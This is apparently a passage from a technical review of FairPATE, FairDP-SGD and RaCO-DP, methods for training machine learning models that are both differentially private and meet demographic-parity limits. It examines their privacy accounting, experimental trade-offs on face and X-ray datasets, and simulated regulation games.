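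The paper's formal analysis is confusing here. Equation 2 sets the probability of answering a query to zero if the label would break the fairness limit, and to q̃ otherwise. But in PATE's accounting, q̃ is the bound on the chance that noise changes the winner, and a q̃ of zero means no privacy loss. An engineer who carried the zero from Equation 2 into that accounting would record no privacy loss for any fairness refusal. That would be correct only if the blank result were certain, which it is not in the 55–45 example.

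A separate analysis of the combined output might show that a fairness refusal uses somewhat less of the privacy budget than a released label, since the blank result hides some information. Yaghini and co-authors don't provide one. Without it, it is safest to count every query that passes the consensus check against the budget as if FairPATE had answered it.

Under that rule, position 4 has no privacy advantage over position 5. An engineer at position 5 could have PATE label the same examples in the same order, then apply the same fairness test with the same counts. With the same random noise, the student would receive the same labels for the same privacy budget. Any measured difference in accuracy would have to come from the accounting or another detail of the experiments.

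A simpler accounting method, which Tran and Fioretto set out in an appendix, gives a sense of how much the choice could matter. It charges a fixed amount for each label, so that m labels cost

$$\varepsilon=\min_{\alpha>1}\left[\frac{m\alpha}{\sigma_2^2}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}\right]$$

where α is a parameter that the engineer chooses to make the bound as tight as possible. With σ₂ = 15 and δ = 0.00001, 1,000 labels cost about ε = 18.8. If 150 of them are fairness refusals and the engineer leaves those out, the total appears to be 17.0, which is about a tenth too low. FairPATE's own accounting gives lower totals because lopsided votes cost less, and the size of the error would depend on which queries it refused.

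It remains unclear how the experiments counted these refusals toward the privacy loss. Yaghini and colleagues used FairPATE again in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, which describes the student's refusals but not the privacy loss from the teachers' refusals. Their notes published with that paper's code don't address it either. The reported values of ε could therefore be correct or too low.

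An engineer could use less of the privacy budget by predicting refusals before the vote. Papernot and colleagues describe a version of PATE that uses the student's predictions to help select queries. In FairPATE, a partly trained student could predict the label of each public example, and the engineer could skip those whose predicted label would fail the fairness test. By the post-processing property, these predictions would add no privacy loss. FairPATE would still need its test after the vote to catch wrong predictions, and those refusals would count in full toward the privacy budget.

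## The measured trade-offs and the comparison with DP-SGD

FairDP-SGD, the companion method, trains a single private model (position 8) and adds a penalty for unequal predictions. For each private example x, it tries to reduce

$$\ell(\omega;x)+\lambda\,\max_{k}\max_{z}\hat\Gamma(z,k;\omega,D_{\text{pub}})$$

The first term is the model's error on the example. The second is a weight λ times the largest gap between any group and everyone else in a public data set.

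Measuring the gap means counting predictions, which causes a problem for gradient training. A tiny change to the model's parameters usually changes no prediction at all, so the count gives no direction in which to move. Yaghini and colleagues therefore replace each prediction with a softened one. If the model gives class k a score s_k, the softened prediction is

$$\frac{\exp(s_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

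where T, the temperature, is very small, for example 0.01. If two classes score 1.1 and 1.0, the first gets 0.99995, close to the 1 that an ordinary count would record. At T = 1 it would get only 0.52. But a low temperature also has a drawback. Once two scores differ by 0.3, the gradient of the softened prediction is practically zero, so only public examples very near the decision boundary can help to close the gap.

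An engineer chooses the weight λ before training and can measure the resulting violation only afterwards, so reaching a violation of 0.05 may take several training runs. Each run uses the private data, and Demelius (2025) stresses in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* that any such tuning leaks more of it. In FairPATE, the engineer sets γ directly as a limit on the labels. This difference matters less at inference, because both methods then apply the fairness filter, which enforces γ.

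### The tests

Yaghini and co-authors used five image data sets:

| Data set | Task | Groups | Images | Unlabelled public images | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | Digit | 2 colours | 60,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| CelebA | Smiling or not | 2 genders | 202,599 | 9,000 | 150 |
| FairFace | Gender | 7 races | 97,698 | 5,000 | 50 |
| UTKFace | Gender | 5 races | 23,705 | 1,500 | 100 |
| CheXpert | Disease in chest X-rays | 3 races | 152,847 | 4,000 | 50 |

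They trained many models on each and reported the ε and violation each model achieved, which can differ from the targets they set. For ColorMNIST and UTKFace, they also compared FairPATE and FairDP-SGD with two other designs. One balances the student's data after the vote (position 5), and the other trains the student with FairDP-SGD's fairness penalty (position 6). All four use the filter.

The table below shows some of their results. The last column is accuracy multiplied by coverage, which assumes that accuracy counts only the queries a model answered.

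| Data set and setting | Method | ε | Violation | Accuracy | Coverage | Correct answers per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, tight fairness | FairPATE | 8.65 | 0.01 | 83.8% | 0.78 | 65 |
| | FairDP-SGD | 8.0 | 0.01 | 81.2% | 0.72 | 58 |
| | Position 5 | 10.0 | 0.01 | 82.6% | 0.82 | 68 |
| | Position 6 | 10.0 | 0.01 | 81.4% | 0.74 | 60 |
| UTKFace, small budget | FairPATE | 2.0 | 0.13 | 74.0% | 0.98 | 73 |
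| | FairDP-SGD | 2.0 | 0.15 | 75.3% | 0.99 | 75 |
| UTKFace, high accuracy | FairPATE | 10.0 | 0.20 | 82.9% | 0.97 | 80 |
| | FairDP-SGD | 10.0 | 0.10 | 81.3% | 0.96 | 78 |
| ColorMNIST, tight fairness | FairPATE | 2.88 | 0.01 | 85.6% | 0.62 | 53 |
| | FairDP-SGD | 1.0 | 0.01 | 85.4% | 0.64 | 55 |
| | Position 5 | 2.88 | 0.01 | 80.9% | 0.69 | 56 |
| | Position 6 | 2.88 | 0.01 | 84.6% | 0.63 | 53 |
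| ColorMNIST, small budget | FairPATE | 1.0 | 0.10 | 73.8% | 1.00 | 74 |
| | FairDP-SGD | 1.0 | 0.10 | 88.8% | 1.00 | 89 |

Accuracy alone is misleading here because it leaves out refused queries. On UTKFace, FairPATE is 83.8% accurate at a fairness violation of 0.01 and 82.9% accurate at 0.20. But out of every 100 queries, the fairer model refuses 22 and the other refuses only 3, so the fairer model gives 15 fewer correct answers.

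Coverage also changes the comparison with position 5. Yaghini and colleagues say that FairPATE's careful use of the privacy budget improves accuracy by up to 5%. FairPATE's largest accuracy lead over position 5 in their table is 4.7 percentage points, on ColorMNIST under tight fairness constraints. But position 5 answers more queries there and gives more correct answers in total. The same is true on UTKFace, although position 5 uses a larger privacy budget.

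### Does FairPATE beat FairDP-SGD?

Yaghini and co-authors conclude that FairPATE performs better than FairDP-SGD, especially with larger privacy budgets. They base this on UTKFace, where their plots show similar accuracy at small budgets and an advantage for FairPATE when the budget is large and the fairness limit is tight. They acknowledge that better tuning of FairDP-SGD might reduce this advantage. The advantage also appears where the privacy guarantee is weak, since at ε = 8.65 one person's record can make a result up to about 5,700 times more likely.

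On ColorMNIST, by contrast, FairDP-SGD does better. With ε = 1 and a fairness violation of 0.10, it reaches 88.8% accuracy and FairPATE reaches 73.8%. FairPATE's most accurate ColorMNIST model reaches 88.5%, with ε = 2.87, the same violation and slightly lower coverage, so FairDP-SGD's ε = 1 model equals or beats it on every measure.

This is probably because FairPATE can label very few images on such a small privacy budget. The consensus check on ColorMNIST adds noise with σ₁ = 110. Under PATE's accounting at δ = 0.00001, the check alone would use up a budget of ε = 1 after about 500 queries, even if the labels themselves used none of it. Because of the noise, fewer than 400 of those queries would pass on average, and the student learns only from these labels. FairDP-SGD trains directly on tens of thousands of private images with their correct labels.

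PATE's dependence on labels also let Yaghini and co-authors control the trade-off more finely and draw a smoother frontier than with FairDP-SGD, because the number of labels is a good guide to the student's accuracy. In separate tests that stopped before training a student, they found that a larger ε let the teachers label more images, while loosening γ had a weaker effect.

For CheXpert, the data set closest to their X-ray example, they plot FairPATE's frontier but don't compare it with FairDP-SGD's.

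### What the filter and the position contribute

The authors also tested their models on UTKFace without the filter. FairPATE's students covered a narrower range of violations and could not reach the tightest limits, since balanced training labels don't guarantee balanced predictions. FairDP-SGD could reach very small violations with a larger λ, but accuracy fell until the model was useless. A model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies demographic parity perfectly, so a strong enough penalty can push training toward such a model. With the filter, both methods reached tight limits and kept their accuracy, but refused more queries.

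Position 6 behaved much like FairDP-SGD. Without the filter, it had smaller violations than FairPATE but lost accuracy. With the filter, the two were similar at loose limits, and FairPATE had better accuracy and coverage at tight limits.

FairPATE and position 5 were also similar at loose limits, where the fairness rule rarely rejects anything. With the filter, they were similar at very small budgets too, where the initial phase never ends. FairPATE was more accurate only at large budgets with tight limits, and the privacy proof doesn't explain this advantage.

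Yaghini and co-authors summarise these comparisons by saying that FairPATE Pareto-dominates similar designs "in most contexts". Their full table allows twelve comparisons with positions 5 and 6. If coverage counts as an objective, FairPATE Pareto-dominates in only three of them, meaning that it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Ignoring differences of 0.01 in coverage raises the count to seven. The table has no error ranges, so it isn't clear how many of the small differences would appear again in another set of training runs.

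### Which method harms small groups less?

Other researchers have compared PATE and DP-SGD by how much accuracy each group loses to privacy. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) showed that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for under-represented groups. In one of its examples, a gender classifier trained with DP-SGD was much less accurate on Black faces than on white ones.

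Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021), in *DP-SGD vs PATE*, asked whether PATE has the same problem. On MNIST, they gave the digit 8 only 500 training images and every other digit 5,000. At the same ε, PATE was at least about twice as accurate on 8s as DP-SGD. They suggest that DP-SGD's noise obscures what a model could learn from rare examples, whereas PATE adds noise only after the teachers have trained. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they halved the number of 8s, and both methods got fewer than 5% of them right.

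Yaghini and colleagues object that this advantage holds only for about 10 teachers, far fewer than the 250 in the original PATE experiments on MNIST. The main comparison actually used 50 teachers, and 10 was the best number in a separate test. But that test does support their point that the advantage depends on using far fewer than 250 teachers. With 250, accuracy on MNIST 8s fell to nearly zero because each teacher had only about two 8s to learn from.

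More teachers can also reduce unequal harm. Tran, Dinh and colleagues (2021), in *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*, measured how much privacy increases the student's expected loss for each group. For a student that uses logistic regression, they prove that the noise in the labels moves its parameters, on average, by no more than

$$\frac{1}{m\,r}\sum_{x}p_x\,\lVert x\rVert$$

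where m is the number of public examples, p_x the chance that noise flips the label of example x, and ‖x‖ the length of its list of features. The number r is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. Larger ensembles have a smaller p_x when the teachers agree. In tests on an income data set, adding teachers narrowed the difference in harm between groups and raised accuracy, though very large ensembles could lose accuracy because each teacher had less data. Stronger regularisation also narrowed the difference in harm on a credit-card data set, but at the cost of accuracy.

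An engineer therefore has to choose enough teachers for their votes to outweigh the noise, but not so many that each trains on almost no examples from a small group. Tran and Fioretto's later paper measures harm in a similar way. None of this work shows whether PATE or DP-SGD is the better basis for demographic parity. A model can satisfy demographic parity by predicting "female" at the same rate for every racial group and still make twice as many mistakes in one of them. Yaghini and co-authors don't report accuracy by group, so their results don't show whether FairPATE has this problem.

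The unequal loss of accuracy under DP-SGD has been hard to remove. Demelius found in 2025 that tuning the settings on private models doesn't reliably reduce it. DPSGD-Global-Adapt, a variant designed to fix the problem, may also depend too heavily on its settings.

### RaCO-DP

Yaghini and Papernot later returned to demographic parity with a method that needs neither teachers nor public data. Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025), in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, introduced RaCO-DP, which extends DP-SGD. It uses the same measure Γ as FairPATE but takes γ as an explicit limit during training. Each training step has four parts:

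1. Draw a random batch of private examples and add up the softened predictions for each group and class.
2. Add random noise to each total. Every record belongs to one group and its softened predictions sum to 1, so one record can change the totals by at most 1 altogether.
3. Update the model as in DP-SGD, with a separate fairness weight λ for each group and class. The noisy totals supply the group sizes that the gradients need.
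4. Use the same totals to estimate each gap, then adjust its weight:

$$\lambda_{z,k}\leftarrow\max\!\left(0,\ \lambda_{z,k}+\eta\,(\hat\Gamma(z,k)-\gamma)\right)$$

where η is the step size. A gap above γ raises its weight, and a gap below γ lowers it. The engineer no longer has to guess which λ will produce the desired violation. By the post-processing property, reusing the totals adds no privacy loss.

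Unlike FairDP-SGD, RaCO-DP measures the gaps on private data, which uses some of the privacy budget and makes batch size important. If a batch contains 100 people from a group and noise shifts one of the totals by 2, the estimated rate moves by about two percentage points. With five people, the same shift could move it by 40 points. The proven guarantee that training converges is therefore weaker when the smallest group is small.

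On three tabular data sets, RaCO-DP was more accurate than earlier private methods at the same ε and at every level of disparity the researchers compared. Some of those methods had an easier task because they protected only the sensitive attribute. On CelebA, a neural network with 6.4 million parameters reached 90% accuracy with a gap of 0.10 at ε = 1, compared with 95% without privacy. RaCO-DP also worked with 18 groups at once on employment data from the US census. It can also enforce limits on other rates, including equality of odds and false negatives, which would suit a diagnostic model better than demographic parity.

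Very small privacy budgets made the result less predictable. On an income data set, lowering ε from 1 to 0.01 reduced accuracy only from about 85% to 80%, but the average gap at ε = 0.01 was about 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval roughly 0.10 wide.

Yaghini, Menart and colleagues also found that clipping can keep a model from meeting a constraint even when no privacy noise is added. They set a target false negative rate of zero on the income data, and the model met it only when the clipping bound C was at least 12.5. With a bound of 2 or less, the model missed more than 60% of the positive cases. FairDP-SGD clips its fairness correction in the same way, which may partly explain why it needs the filter.

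The RaCO-DP researchers don't compare their method with FairPATE. Both papers use CelebA, but the FairPATE paper gives its CelebA results only as a plotted frontier, and for a different network. RaCO-DP has practical advantages, since its models answer every query and the operator doesn't have to keep a running count by group. But its fairness limit applies to the training data and may not hold for the people who later use the model. The researchers also chose their settings after 200 trial runs, while the privacy accounting they describe covers a single run, so Demelius's warning about tuning applies here too.

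Based on their results, they suggest that the conflict between privacy and fairness may be less serious than researchers had believed. The losses from privacy were smallest with simple models and large data sets, and were larger for the neural network on CelebA.

### Using another data set's frontier

A regulator who wants to see the trade-offs before setting limits may lack access to the company's private data. The company could plot the trade-off frontier itself, but if it published many models trained on the same people's data, those people's privacy losses would add up. In the FairPATE paper, Yaghini and colleagues therefore asked whether a frontier from one data set could guide decisions about another.

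Yaghini and co-authors found that the frontiers for UTKFace and FairFace had very similar shapes, although accuracy differed. The frontiers for CelebA and CheXpert looked different. The researchers judged the similarity from plots, without a numerical measure, and UTKFace and FairFace are unusually similar data sets. Both consist of faces, both tasks are to predict gender with race as the sensitive attribute, and the models for both started from the same type of pretrained network.

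*Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* tests the idea further by simulating a company and two regulators, one for privacy and one for fairness. The company wants accuracy, and each regulator can fine it in proportion to how far its model exceeds the regulator's limit. The players take turns adjusting ε and γ along a shared frontier, which they update by training new models. In one simulation, the regulators used the FairFace dataset and the company used UTKFace. The game still settled on models that generally met the regulators' limits, and the company's model was about 2% more accurate than the regulators'.

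Letting the company move first instead of the regulators greatly weakened the privacy guarantee for a modest gain in accuracy. On average, ε rose by 4, which makes the bound on how much one record can change the probability of any result about 55 times looser. Accuracy and coverage each rose by about five percentage points, and the gap between groups grew by 0.02.

Without fines, the company exceeded at least one of the limits in every simulation. Well-chosen fines eliminated the fairness violations without reducing accuracy, but a smaller fairness fine would have allowed up to 8% more coverage. Yaghini and colleagues caution that limits based on one task, such as predicting age, may be too strict or too loose for another, such as predicting gender.
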